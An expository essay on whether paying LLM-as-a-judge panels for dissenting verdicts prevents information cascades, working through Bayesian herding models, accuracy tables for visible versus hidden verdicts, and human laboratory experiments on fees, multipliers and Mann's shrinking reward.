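# Can paying AI judges to dissent stop cascades, and what does it cost in accuracy?

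## How a cascade forms and what a payoff for dissent is

Developers increasingly use large language models as AI judges to evaluate what other language models produce. A judge may grade or score an answer, compare two answers, or return a verdict on a case. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses: scoring outputs for training, moderating content, deciding whether a draft goes back for revision, and arbitrating between other AI agents. Because any single judge has its quirks, developers often put several on a panel and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), for example, took the majority label of nine models from seven families.

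Panels differ in whether the judges see each other's verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a well-known design of each kind. In PoLL (Panel of LLM evaluators), the models score an answer separately and the system pools their scores. ChatEval has the models debate for several turns before it counts their verdicts. Newer designs often allow some contact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) examines a strict judge and a lenient judge who read each other's last score and reasons before revising their own. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) evaluates CodeVisionary, a system whose agents first report independently and then negotiate towards a shared score. Contact can also be unplanned, because an earlier judge's score may stay in the text that the next judge receives. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of these systems, warns of groupthink if one agent's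 opinion keeps swaying the rest, and *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found language models generally more prone to such behaviour than a human benchmark.

Suppose nine AI judges take turns grading one answer as correct or incorrect, and each sees all the earlier verdicts. If the first two make the same mistake, the third may go along with them against its own reading of the answer. The fourth then sees three matching verdicts, and the panel can end up unanimous and wrong. One proposed remedy is a payoff for dissent, a bonus for judges who choose the verdict that fewer judges have chosen so far.

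A judge's private signal is the evidence it has before it sees anyone else's verdict. The lead is the number of verdicts for the more popular answer minus the number for the other. Herding means following others' choices more than one's own evidence. A cascade is a stricter case, a run of verdicts in which each judge would give the same verdict whatever its private signal. Individual accuracy is the average share of judges who are right, and majority accuracy is the share of cases in which the panel's majority verdict is right. These two measures can move in opposite directions.

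### Why the third judge ignores its own evidence

The standard account of cascades comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) asked why people converge so quickly on the same behaviour, and so often on the wrong one. One of their examples resembles a judging panel. A referee hears that another journal has rejected a paper and, knowing that no referee can assess quality perfectly, leans towards rejecting it too. A third referee, who hears of two rejections, leans further. Each referee makes sensible use of what the others seem to have found, and none of them is lazy or wants to conform.

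Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same conclusion and illustrated it with a hundred diners who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. General opinion favours A by 51 to 49, but 99 of the diners have a private tip that B is better. The one diner whose tip favours A chooses first. The second diner's tip and the first diner's choice cancel out, so she follows general opinion and goes to A. The third diner learns nothing from her choice, since she would have gone to A with either tip. The third diner is therefore in the same position, and all hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee called the damage a "herd externality". If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have learned of it and chosen B, and so would everyone after.

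In the 1992 model, applied to a panel of judges, the answer under review is at the outset equally likely to be correct or incorrect. Each judge receives a private signal that matches the truth with probability q, greater than one half, and the signals are independent given the truth. The judges speak in a fixed order, see all earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them, and earn a fixed reward for being right. When the evidence is exactly balanced, a judge follows its own signal.

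By Bayes' rule, a signal for "correct" multiplies the odds on that verdict by q/(1 − q), and a signal against it divides the odds by the same factor. Opposite signals therefore cancel, and d more signals for "correct" than against it give odds of (q/(1 − q))^d to 1. With q = 2/3 the factor is 2, so the odds are 2 to 1 after one net signal and 4 to 1 after two.

The first judge has only its own signal and follows it, so the second judge can infer that signal from the verdict. The second judge also follows its own signal, which either agrees with the first or leaves the evidence balanced, so its verdict reveals its signal too. If both say "correct" and q is 2/3, the third judge starts from odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "correct". A contrary signal only lowers them to 2 to 1, so it does best to say "correct" whatever its signal. The cascade doesn't depend on q being 2/3. All signals have equal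 quality, so two on one side outweigh one on the other, and a cascade begins as soon as the lead reaches two. If the first two judges disagree, their signals cancel and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

After that, the public record stops gaining information. The fourth judge sees a lead of three, but the third verdict would have been the same with either signal, so the odds are still 4 to 1 and the fourth judge faces the same decision as the third. The same holds for every later judge, so the lead can keep growing while the evidence behind it remains a surplus of two signals.

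Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this with a regime in which people see their predecessors' signals as well as their actions. Later people can then see each new signal even if the person who received it followed the crowd, so a long enough run of contrary signals reverses the crowd's choice. Judges that pass on their reasons, like the pair in *Beyond Consensus*, presumably fall somewhere between the two regimes. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this theory, shows that wrong cascades can still form and last for ever when each person sees the signal of only the person just ahead.

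A cascade is fragile because so little evidence supports it. If one more signal of ordinary quality becomes public and points against the crowd, the odds favoring the crowd's verdict fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A judge with a contrary signal is then exactly balanced between the two verdicts and goes back to following that signal. The weak evidence also makes paying for dissent appealing. Even without that extra public signal, a judge whose own signal disagrees with the crowd favors the popular verdict at odds of only 2:1, and so already has modest doubt about it before any bonus is offered. How large the bonus must be requires a separate calculation.

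### Nine judges, with verdicts visible or hidden

If q = 2/3 and we count the judges in pairs, both members of a pair have the right signal with probability 4/9, both have the wrong one with probability 1/9, and their signals differ with probability 4/9. The first pair to agree starts the cascade, so the cascade is right with probability (4/9)/(5/9) = 4/5. In a long sequence some pair is bound to agree, so the panel settles on the wrong verdict one time in five. Adding judges cannot reduce this error rate, because learning stops when the odds reach 4 to 1.

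The figure depends on the rule for ties. In the 1992 paper, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. This makes the second verdict a less reliable guide to the second signal, and at q = 2/3 the long-run cascade is then right only five times in seven. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers both this rule and one in which balanced judges always follow their own signal. Under the second rule, the cascade is right four times in five. Banerjee also chose that rule, because it keeps herding to a minimum. The numbers below for visible panels are therefore somewhat generous.

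Nine judges make four pairs and one left over. The judges disagree within all four pairs with probability (4/9)^4, about 3.9%. In the other 96.1% of cases a cascade has started, and four-fifths of those cascades are right, or 76.9% of all cases. Otherwise the vote is tied at four each and the ninth judge decides it, correctly two times in three, which adds 2.6 percentage points. The majority is therefore right 79.5% of the time. Individually, the first two judges are each right 66.7% of the time, the next pair 74.1%, the third pair 77.4%, the fourth pair 78.8% and the ninth judge 79.5%, for an average of 74.8% across the nine judges.

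If judges can't see each other's verdicts, each follows its own signal, and individual accuracy drops to 66.7%. The majority is right whenever at least five of the nine signals are right, which has a binomial probability of 85.5%.

The hidden panel is the setting of the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for voters who are each right with the same probability q, above one half, and independently of each other. The probability of a correct majority then increases with the size of the group (for odd numbers) and approaches certainty. It approaches certainty because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles at q as the group grows, and q is more than half. Visible verdicts break the independence condition, but hiding them does not guarantee independence, because judges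 who share misleading evidence or ways of thinking will err together even if they never communicate.

The gap between the two panels widens with size. These figures all follow from the same model at q = 2/3:

| Judges | Majority accuracy, hidden | Majority accuracy, visible | Individual accuracy, hidden | Individual accuracy, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.1% | 74.1% | 66.7% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 77.4% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
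| 7 | 82.7% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 73.6% |
| 9 | 85.5% | 79.5% | 66.7% | 74.8% |
| 25 | 95.8% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 78.1% |

With three judges, visible verdicts don't reduce the majority's accuracy. If the first two judges agree, they already form a majority, and if they disagree, the third follows its own signal anyway. With five or more judges, visible verdicts do reduce accuracy. The majority verdict of seven judges who can't see each other's verdicts is more accurate than that of any number of judges who can see earlier ones.

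A judge who sees earlier verdicts has more information and is more likely to be right, but a panel of such judges reaches worse decisions. A majority of nine needs only five correct verdicts, so any beyond the fifth don't change the result. When the visible panel's majority is right, an average of 8.3 judges are right; when it is wrong, an average of 0.9 are. For the hidden panel, the averages are 6.4 and 3.6. Visibility adds correct verdicts mostly where the majority already has enough, and removes them where a few more would have changed the result. The visible panel's majority always matches the ninth judge's verdict, so the panel is exactly as accurate as that judge.

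Unanimity also loses most of its value as evidence. The visible panel is unanimous in five cases out of nine, and one in five of those unanimous verdicts is wrong. The hidden panel is unanimous less than 3% of the time, but only one in 513 of its unanimous verdicts is wrong.

### Stronger signals, finer scales and the order of judging

Full cascades need a limit on how convincing one judge's private signal can be, as in the two-signal model. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a crowd can settle on the wrong choice if and only if this limit exists. Without it, a judge eventually gets evidence strong enough to break a wrong run, however long, and the sequence ends on the right verdict. They also distinguished cascades from herds, in which judges settle on one answer although each would still have dissented on a strong enough contrary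 signal. When signals are bounded but vary continuously, a herd can stay wrong for good because such contrary signals become too rare, as the run lengthens, to correct the error.

For a panel of ordinary size, unbounded signals help less than the theorem might suggest. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that learning can then be so slow that an observer could not tell it from a cascade. In *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, Mann (2022) calculated an example with normally distributed signals, which have no upper limit on their strength, and again made a lone agent right two times in three. When 25 rational agents chose in turn, the number of correct choices had a large peak at 25 and a smaller one at zero. Individual accuracy was higher than with independent choices, but majority accuracy was lower. So the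 pattern in the nine-judge example does not depend on strict cascades.

AI judges often give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A fine enough scale reveals more of each judge's private signal, but adding options doesn't always help and can make things worse. The 2021 survey describes a model in which the truth is either 0 or 1, and people choose among evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth. If signals are right 70% of the time, three options are worse than two because the first person chooses the middle option whatever their signal, which reveals nothing, and everyone else does the same. Going from three options to five cuts the long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three.

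The order in which judges vote also matters. If the first judge is known to be slightly more reliable than the others, the second will defer to it, and so will every later judge. The panel's verdict then reflects only the first judge's signal. The survey mentions an old precaution against this. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from least to most senior. A developer who mixes strong and weak models on one panel has the same reason to have the strong ones vote after the weak ones.

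### Two ways to pay for dissent

In the basic model, a judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A flat bonus adds a fixed payment, b, for choosing the less popular answer, whether or not it is correct. A truth-contingent bonus adds b only if the judge chooses the less popular answer and that answer is correct.

| Judge's verdict | No bonus | Flat bonus | Truth-contingent bonus |
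|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Popular and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less popular and correct | 1 | 1 + b | 1 + b |
| Less popular and wrong | 0 | b | 0 |

The two schemes differ only in the bottom row. A flat bonus greater than 1 makes a judge dissent even when it is certain that the popular verdict is right, so it knowingly gives a wrong verdict. A truth-contingent bonus, however large, gives that judge no reason to dissent. Mann concludes more generally that the reward must still depend on accuracy, since otherwise people have a motive to find and state a unique opinion regardless of whether it is true.

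Economists have studied something close to a flat bonus, called congestion, where an option pays less as more predecessors choose it, whatever its quality. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) showed that herds cannot occur if congestion can grow large enough to outweigh any belief about which option is better. Later people learn from a switch away from the crowd to the extent that it reveals private information, but it may reveal none. People can keep switching between the options forever purely because of the payoffs. This is still a cascade, because no choice depends on a private signal, even though a panel doing it would look healthily divided. An earlier version of the paper (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2012) found that congestion could either raise or lower the share of people who choose the better option, which in a panel is individual accuracy.

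*Herding driven by the desire to differ*, a 2019 paper on congestion costs, shows that a preference for being different may make everyone except one person more likely to match their predecessors. If the second judge agrees with the first despite a reward for disagreeing, the third can infer that the second had good evidence, and so follows more readily than it would have without the reward. The number of dissenting verdicts is therefore a poor test of whether a flat bonus has worked, though this does not mean that such bonuses always fail.

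Mann's own proposal is truth-contingent. The reward for a correct choice shrinks as more people have already made that choice, on a schedule that makes it rational for each agent to rely on its private signal alone. If such a scheme worked perfectly with the nine judges above, majority accuracy would rise from 79.5% to 85.5% and individual accuracy would fall from 74.8% to 66.7%. Both changes occur because the scheme makes judges disregard information that would have helped them individually.

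Mann's rewards are also harder to administer, because they can be paid only after someone finds out which verdict was correct, whereas a flat bonus requires only a count of the verdicts. Much of what AI judges grade has no answer key. A developer who controls what each judge sees can achieve the same independence without any payment by hiding the earlier verdicts. Mann looked for an alternative because such control is rarely plausible in open settings such as online reviews.

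The theory makes three assumptions that language models may not satisfy:

- Private signals are independent given the truth, whereas models with similar training may misread the same answer in the same way.
- Judges update by Bayes' rule and discount verdicts that were themselves copies, unlike the naive imitators that Eyster and Rabin, in *Rational and Naive Herding*, describe, who treat every earlier choice as fresh evidence and become fully confident even when wrong.
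- Judges respond to payoffs, which in Mann's model means that they either reason correctly from a known reward scheme or adapt to it through repeated reinforcement, and a model that merely reads about a bonus in its instructions may do neither.

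## Human voters paid to agree, or charged for agreeing

The experiments closest to a payoff for dissent used human volunteers. None used a flat bonus or a truth-contingent bonus exactly as defined above, but several changed what people earned for agreeing with the crowd, and one paid people for the crowd's accuracy instead of their own.

### Cascades that break without any bonus

Anderson and Holt first produced cascades experimentally in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Six people took turns guessing which of two equally likely states was true. Each had a private signal that was right two times in three, saw the earlier guesses and earned a reward for a correct guess. Cascades formed, but people followed them less strictly than the theory predicts. Goeree and colleagues note that participants whose signal contradicted a cascade broke it more than a quarter of the time, and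 even those whose signal supported it did so nearly 5% of the time.

Sequences of six people are too short to show what happens after a cascade breaks, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. A cascade formed in every sequence, but only 25 sequences had one that lasted to the end. None of the 56 sequences with 40 people and the weaker signals had one that lasted. Cascades typically collapsed soon after forming, and then a new one formed. When the new cascade favored the other answer, the switch was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

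The switches tended to go the right way because 84% of breaks came from people with a contrary signal. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often. Suppose that signals are right two times in three and a cascade has just begun. For a person with a contrary signal, the cascade's answer still has a 2/3 chance of being right, so breaking the cascade costs a third of the prize on average. For a person whose signal supports the cascade, breaking it costs seven-ninths of the prize. Breaks therefore come mostly from people with contrary evidence, and those who choose later can treat a break as a sign of such evidence. In this model, every choice reveals some information, and beliefs converge on the truth if the sequence is long enough.

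These results complicate any test of a payoff for dissent, because human herds often break without one. A bonus or fee can only add to the dissent that already occurs.

### Paying for the majority's accuracy

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, used the same kind of guessing task but varied what people were paid for. When people were paid for guessing correctly themselves, Anderson and Holt's cascades appeared again. When they were paid if the majority of guesses was right, cascades became much rarer. Paying them more for matching the majority than for being correct produced substantial cascades.

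The third result is easy to understand, since people who earn more by matching the majority have good reason to copy it. A developer who scores AI judges by how often they match the panel's consensus creates a similar incentive. The second result is less obvious, because the rule changes what a verdict is worth to the person who gives it rather than rewarding dissent itself.

Suppose each judge on a panel of five has a signal that is right two times in three. The first two judges have said "correct", and the third has a signal for "incorrect". As before, the odds are 2 to 1 that the answer is correct. If the third judge is rewarded for its own accuracy, it should say "correct", which has a 66.7% chance of being right.

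Now suppose that the reward depends on the majority. If the third judge says "correct", the majority is settled and is right with probability 66.7%. If it says "incorrect", the vote stands at two to one and the last two judges can still overturn it. Suppose that they follow their own signals:

- If the answer really is correct, which has probability 2/3, the majority goes wrong only if both remaining signals are wrong. It is therefore right with probability 8/9.
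- If the answer is incorrect, which has probability 1/3, the majority is right only if both remaining signals are right, with probability 4/9.

Together these give (2/3 × 8/9) + (1/3 × 4/9) = 20/27, or 74.1%. The third judge's dissent raises the panel's chance of being right by 7.4 percentage points, even though the dissenting verdict is probably wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the whole panel. When all the judges earn the same reward for the same outcome, none can gain by being the only one to depart from the strategies that make the majority most accurate. With an odd number of judges and equally good signals, that means each judge votes its own signal. Paying for majority accuracy therefore gives the nine judges in the earlier example a reason to vote their own signals, which makes the majority right 85.5% of the time instead of 79.5%. Judges may still copy others once one side has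 enough votes to win, but those later votes change neither the outcome nor anyone's pay.

The incentive is fairly weak, however. In the five-judge example, dissent lowers the third judge's own accuracy by 33.3 points and raises the panel's by 7.4. If more than 2/11 of the reward depends on the judge's own accuracy and the rest on the panel's, the judge does better to copy. The judge also has to take into account that a verdict that is probably wrong, given what it has seen, can still help the group. Hung and Plott found that enough people acted as if they understood this to cut cascades sharply, even though nobody told them to dissent.

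### A fee for each person who has already chosen the same answer

*Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) tested direct charges and rewards for agreement. The experiment ran online in 2002, and more than 2,400 people took part in the versions described here. In most versions, groups of 20 people chose in turn between two investments, A and B, only one of which would succeed. Everyone knew that A had a 55% chance of succeeding. Each person also saw the earlier choices and received a private tip that was right 60% of the time. A correct choice earned 10 points, and each point was a ticket in a lottery for prizes of 1,000 euros.

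The "Early bird" version charged people 0.4 points for each predecessor who had made the same choice. Everyone received 5 points at the start to prevent losses. Like the flat bonus, the charge did not depend on whether the choice was right, but it grew with the lead. Joining the more popular side cost more than joining the other side, by 0.4 points for each vote in the lead.

Drehmann and colleagues worked out when this fee should break a cascade. Suppose the first person has a tip for A and chooses A. If the second person has a tip for B, the two tips cancel and the chance that A is right returns to the original 55%. Choosing A then earns 5.5 points on average before the fee and choosing B earns 4.5, so A is worth one point more. The extra fee for choosing A when it leads by one is only 0.4 points, so the second person chooses A whichever tip they have. The third person therefore learns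 nothing from that choice. With a tip for B, the third person still values A at one point more than B, and the extra fee at a lead of two is 0.8 points, so they choose A too.

At a lead of three, the extra fee is 1.2 points, which is enough to make the fourth person choose B if their tip is for B. They will still choose A if their tip is for A, since the chance of A is then 73%. The fourth choice therefore reveals the fourth tip, and the group starts to learn again. But a person who chooses B still thinks A is more likely, by 55% to 45%, so the group gets this information by paying someone to give the less likely answer.

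The fee doesn't end cascades permanently. If the fourth person has a tip for A and chooses it, a later tip for B lowers the chance of A to 65%, instead of 55% as before. People then choose A whatever their tips until its lead reaches eight. At that point the extra fee of 3.2 points exceeds the advantage of about 2.9 points that A still has for someone with a tip for B.

The fee can also produce dissent that reveals nothing about the dissenter's tip. Suppose the first eight people have chosen A in this way, and the next three have tips for B and choose B. Of the five tips revealed so far, three are for B and two are for A. If the twelfth person has a tip for A, the tips balance and the chance of A is again 55%. But A still leads by five votes, so choosing A costs 2 points more in fees and earns only 1 point more on average. The twelfth person should therefore choose B with either tip. Eyster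 and colleagues described the same danger in their theory of congestion, where people may switch because of the payoffs alone.

Drehmann and colleagues also ran a version called "Network", which paid people either 0.4 points or 1 point for every group member who made the same choice, earlier or later. The results of paying people to agree and charging them for agreeing were as follows:

| Version | Groups split 10 to 10 | Runs of the same choice per group | Average length, runs of A | Average length, runs of B |
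|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or payment | 9.2% | 9.84 | 2.45 | 1.59 |
| Early bird, 0.4 fee | 26.9% | 10.38 | 2.14 | 1.70 |
| Network, 0.4 payment | 0% | 8.55 | 3.51 | 1.39 |
| Network, 1 point payment | 0% | 4.50 | 4.38 | 4.50 |

In the Network groups with the larger payment for agreement, the side that was ahead after the second person usually stayed ahead to the end. The correlation between the early lead and the final lead was 0.86, compared with 0.08 without any payment. The first two choices could therefore decide the outcome for the other 18 people.

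The fee had a smaller effect. Runs of A became shorter and runs of B slightly longer, and there were a few more runs overall. The clearest change was in even splits, which occurred in 7 of the 26 Early bird groups.

If 20 people each followed a tip that was right 60% of the time, only 11.7% of groups would split evenly. The share was higher among these 26 groups. With so few groups, the difference could partly be luck, but it suggests that some people were choosing whichever side had fewer votes instead of following their own tips. That would keep the count level without revealing much about the tips.

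Another version, "Hipster", gave similar results. It charged voters for matching earlier votes and paid them the same amount when later votes matched theirs. Voters seemed to give little thought to what later voters would do, so Hipster probably worked much like a plain fee. Half of its groups split evenly when the amount was 0.4 points, and five of six did when it was 1 point. A group of 20 that splits evenly has no majority verdict. On a panel with an odd number of judges, a fee that keeps the votes evenly split would leave the decision to the last judge.

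Drehmann and colleagues do not report how often people in the Early bird groups were right. Their experiment shows that a fee can break up herds, but not whether the fee made individuals or the majority more accurate.

People also herded less than the theory predicts. Without a fee, they followed their own tip in 75% of decisions, against a predicted 59%. In theory, a second person with a tip for B should copy a first person who chose A, but only 18% did. Across all the cases where people should have joined a cascade against their own tip, 34% did. At a lead of three, most of the people the fee should have persuaded to dissent would probably have dissented without it.

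Following one's own tip more often does not guarantee good results either. In another version without a fee, where people also saw what those before them had earned in unrelated rounds, 56% of choices were right, compared with the 60% expected from always following one's own tip.

### Odds that pay only for correct answers

Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2012), in *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment*, tested payoffs that depended on whether an answer was correct. They gave 120 two-choice quiz questions to Hokkaido University students, with 120 students in the first experiment and 104 in the second. Each experiment had two groups, whose members answered one after another. The students answered each question alone, then with a count of earlier answers, and finally with a multiplier for each answer. A correct answer earned 2 points in the first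 two conditions. In the last, it earned as many points as its multiplier, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

The multiplier for an option is (earlier answers + 1) / (earlier answers choosing that option + 1). For example, if one student has chosen A and eight have chosen B, a correct A earns 10/2 = 5 points and a correct B earns 10/9, or about 1.1. As with racetrack odds or prediction market prices, a correct answer earns more when fewer people have chosen it.

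A student who has no idea which answer is correct would normally join the eight. With the multipliers, choosing A earns more on average unless the student is at least 82% sure of B. Copying the minority therefore becomes attractive, even though the scheme pays only for correct answers. For example, a student who gives B a 75% chance of being correct earns more on average by choosing A, which is probably wrong.

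A student who can't assign probabilities to the two answers might instead look for a strategy that guarantees the same average return whichever is right. Choosing A with probability 2/11 and B with probability 9/11 does this, with an average return of 10/11 of a point. As the number of earlier answers grows, the probability of choosing each answer approaches its share of the votes so far. Game theorists call this a max-min strategy because it maximizes the worst possible average return.

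Copying in proportion to the votes is much less dangerous than following the majority. Suppose a fraction p of the students don't know the answer and copy in this way, while everyone else knows it. If the correct answer has a share z of the votes so far, the next student chooses it with probability (1 − p) + pz, which is greater than z whenever p and z are both below 1. The share of correct votes therefore tends to rise, however many of the early votes are wrong. When uninformed students respond more than proportionally to the majority, a wrong answer that takes the lead can keep it.

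Mori and colleagues estimated how uninformed students behaved by assuming that students who knew an answer always gave it and that the rest guessed. If 60% of students answered a question correctly on their own, for example, then 20% knew the answer and half of the other 80% guessed it. With the counts, uninformed students overreacted to the majority. Near an even split in the first experiment, each extra percentage point in an answer's share of the votes raised their chance of choosing it by about two points. With the multipliers, the increase was close to one point, as the max-min strategy requires. This held when each answer had between a quarter and three-quarters of the votes. When the popular answer had a larger share, their chance of choosing it stayed at about three-quarters, apparently because some students liked to bet on long shots.

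In their model, the majority can settle permanently on the wrong answer only if the share of uninformed people exceeds a threshold (a phase transition, in physics terms). Mori and colleagues estimated the threshold at about 86% with the counts and about 96% with the multipliers. Both estimates depend heavily on behavior near an even split, where the data are noisy, so they conclude only that the threshold is higher with multipliers.

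Their data also let us compare the two kinds of accuracy. They kept 344 of the 480 sequences of answers, discarding those that did not fit the assumption about guessing. The majority was wrong in 51 of these with the counts and in 40 with the multipliers, so majority accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.4%. Most of the gain was on moderately hard questions, which 55% to 65% of students could answer alone. On the hardest questions, where nearly everyone was guessing, the number of wrong majorities fell only from 34 to 32 out of 81.

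Individually, however, uninformed students were right less often with the multipliers than with the counts, except on the hardest questions. When most of the crowd was right, they would have done well to copy it, but the multipliers gave some of them an incentive to disagree.

The discarded sequences matter too, because many came from questions that most students got wrong on their own. A developer can't remove such cases from an AI panel's work in advance. The published results for all 480 sequences group them by the share of students who were right. Taking the midpoint of each group gives a rough estimate of individual accuracy:

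| | Answering alone | Counts, fixed reward | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy (approximate) | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Sequences with over 55% right | 278 | 316 | 310 |
| Sequences with 45% to 55% right | 81 | 14 | 32 |
| Sequences with under 45% right | 121 | 150 | 138 |

On the full set of questions, individual accuracy was about two points lower with the multipliers than with the counts. The multipliers led to 12 fewer clearly wrong majorities, but also 6 fewer clearly right ones, and more close results. If the close results split evenly between right and wrong, majority accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. The benefit to the majority therefore looks much smaller when the questions that misled most students are included.

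The design leaves some doubt about even these modest effects. Students always saw the multipliers last, after answering the same question at least twice. The screen also showed multipliers instead of counts, so the display changed along with the payoff. The stakes were also tiny. In the first experiment, one point was worth one yen, or about one US cent, so the long-shot answer in the example above would have earned five cents.

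### The same judge under each payoff

The experiments used different tasks, so their results can't be ranked directly. The table instead applies their payoffs to the earlier example of the third judge on a panel of five, where signals are right two times in three and the first two verdicts were "correct". It gives the judge's expected reward, with a correct verdict worth 1 before any adjustment. The fee is 4% of the reward for each earlier verdict the judge matches, the same proportion as in Early bird. The majority-accuracy row assumes that the last two judges follow their own signals.

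| Payoff | Signal "incorrect": agree | Signal "incorrect": dissent | Signal "correct": agree | Signal "correct": dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Majority accuracy | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Own accuracy minus the fee | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Multiplier | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

Under both pay for majority accuracy and the multiplier, the judge dissents when its signal is "incorrect" and agrees when its signal is "correct", so its verdict reveals its signal. A dissenting verdict has only a one-in-three chance of being right. This loss of accuracy is unavoidable here, because a judge who thought the less popular verdict more likely to be right would have given it anyway for the ordinary reward.

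The fee is too small to change the verdict. It would not break a fresh cascade at any point on a panel of nine. Even after eight identical verdicts, it lowers the payoff from copying by only 0.32, which leaves copying worth 0.33 more than dissent. Early bird's fee could work at a lead of three only because its tips were weak. To make the third judge reveal its signal, the fee per matching predecessor would have to exceed 1/6 of the reward. Above 7/18, the judge would dissent even with a signal for "correct", and its verdict would again reveal nothing. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how reliable the judges are before setting the fee.

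The multiplier changes with the vote count, which delays cascades but doesn't prevent them. Each informative verdict for "correct" doubles the odds in its favor, while the multiplier on "incorrect" rises only by one. If the first four judges all follow their own signals and say "correct", a fifth with a contrary signal has an expected reward of 0.89 for agreeing and 0.56 for dissenting, so it copies them. The odds that the panel is right are then 16 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 when an ordinary cascade begins. Mann's schedule of rewards is designed to keep every judge following its own signal throughout.

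Like Mann's rewards, pay for majority accuracy and the multiplier have the drawback that someone must find out the right answer before paying. The fee can be charged without knowing the right answer, but the human experiments offer no evidence that it improves accuracy.

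## A reward that shrinks as an answer becomes popular

The multipliers that Mori and colleagues tested raised the premium on the less popular answer too slowly to prevent cascades. Mann worked out how fast the premium has to grow for every judge to keep following its own signal. Mann's rule divides the reward for a correct verdict by a fixed number, once for each earlier judge that gave the same verdict. If a lone judge is right two times in three, that number is 2. The first judge to give the correct verdict earns 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. A wrong verdict earns nothing.

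### Why the reward has to halve

Mann's agents choose in turn between A and B under the same conditions as the judges in the two-signal model, except that their private signals are numbers. Each signal is drawn from a bell curve centered on +1 if A is correct and on −1 if B is. A positive signal favors A, a negative one favors B, and a signal farther from zero is stronger evidence. An agent acting alone would choose by the sign of its signal and be right with probability q.

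Suppose that a correct A pays f(A) and a correct B pays f(B). An agent expects to earn P(A) × f(A) by choosing A and P(B) × f(B) by choosing B, so it chooses A when

P(A) / P(B) > f(B) / f(A).

An agent whose signal is exactly zero learns nothing from it. If the rewards make this agent indifferent between A and B, then any agent with a positive signal will choose A and any agent with a negative signal will choose B, just as they would have done alone. The problem is to find rewards that keep the zero-signal agent indifferent whatever the earlier choices were.

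If all the earlier agents followed their own signals, m choices of A and n choices of B give odds of Q^(m − n) that A is correct, where Q = q/(1 − q). The agent with a zero signal is indifferent between A and B if the ratio of rewards, f(B)/f(A), equals these odds. Paying Q^(−m) for a correct A and Q^(−n) for a correct B makes them equal.

The argument assumes that earlier agents followed their own signals, and the rewards ensure that they do. The first agent has only its own signal to follow. The second knows this, so it can infer the first agent's signal from its choice, and the rewards then lead it to follow its own signal too. The third can infer both earlier signals in the same way, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent.

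Suppose q = 2/3, and three judges on a panel have said "correct" and one has said "incorrect". The odds are then 4 to 1 that the answer is correct. The next judge is paid 1/8 for saying "correct" if that is right, and 1/2 for saying "incorrect" if that is right. If its signal is contrary, "correct" has a 2/3 chance of being right, so its expected reward is 0.08 for agreeing with the majority and 0.17 for dissenting. If its signal is supporting, its expected reward is 0.11 for agreeing and 0.06 for dissenting. In both cases, the judge's expected reward is higher if it reports its own signal.

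The reward for each verdict depends only on how many judges have already given it, so nobody needs to track the order of the votes. The total payout never exceeds Q/(Q − 1), which is 2 here, however large the panel. Nine judges would earn a total of about 1.95 on average, whereas paying 1 for every correct verdict would cost 6.

### What happens when the penalty is too weak or too strong

A designer rarely knows q exactly, so Mann also calculated what happens when the reward shrinks by some other factor, β. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary reward for being right, and setting it below 1 increases the reward for copying. Mann computed the probability of every possible sequence of choices for groups of 3 to 25, with q = 2/3.

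Majority accuracy peaked at β = 2 for every group size, where it equaled the accuracy that Condorcet's theorem gives for independent voters. Larger groups gained more because cascades had lowered their accuracy more. At β = 2, individual accuracy was only 2/3, the same as for a lone agent. Individual accuracy was highest when β was slightly above 1, because a weak penalty for copying makes early choices more informative, which helps later agents. Raising β above 2 reduced majority accuracy, and very high values left it lower than the ordinary reward did. Values below 1 always reduced majority accuracy.

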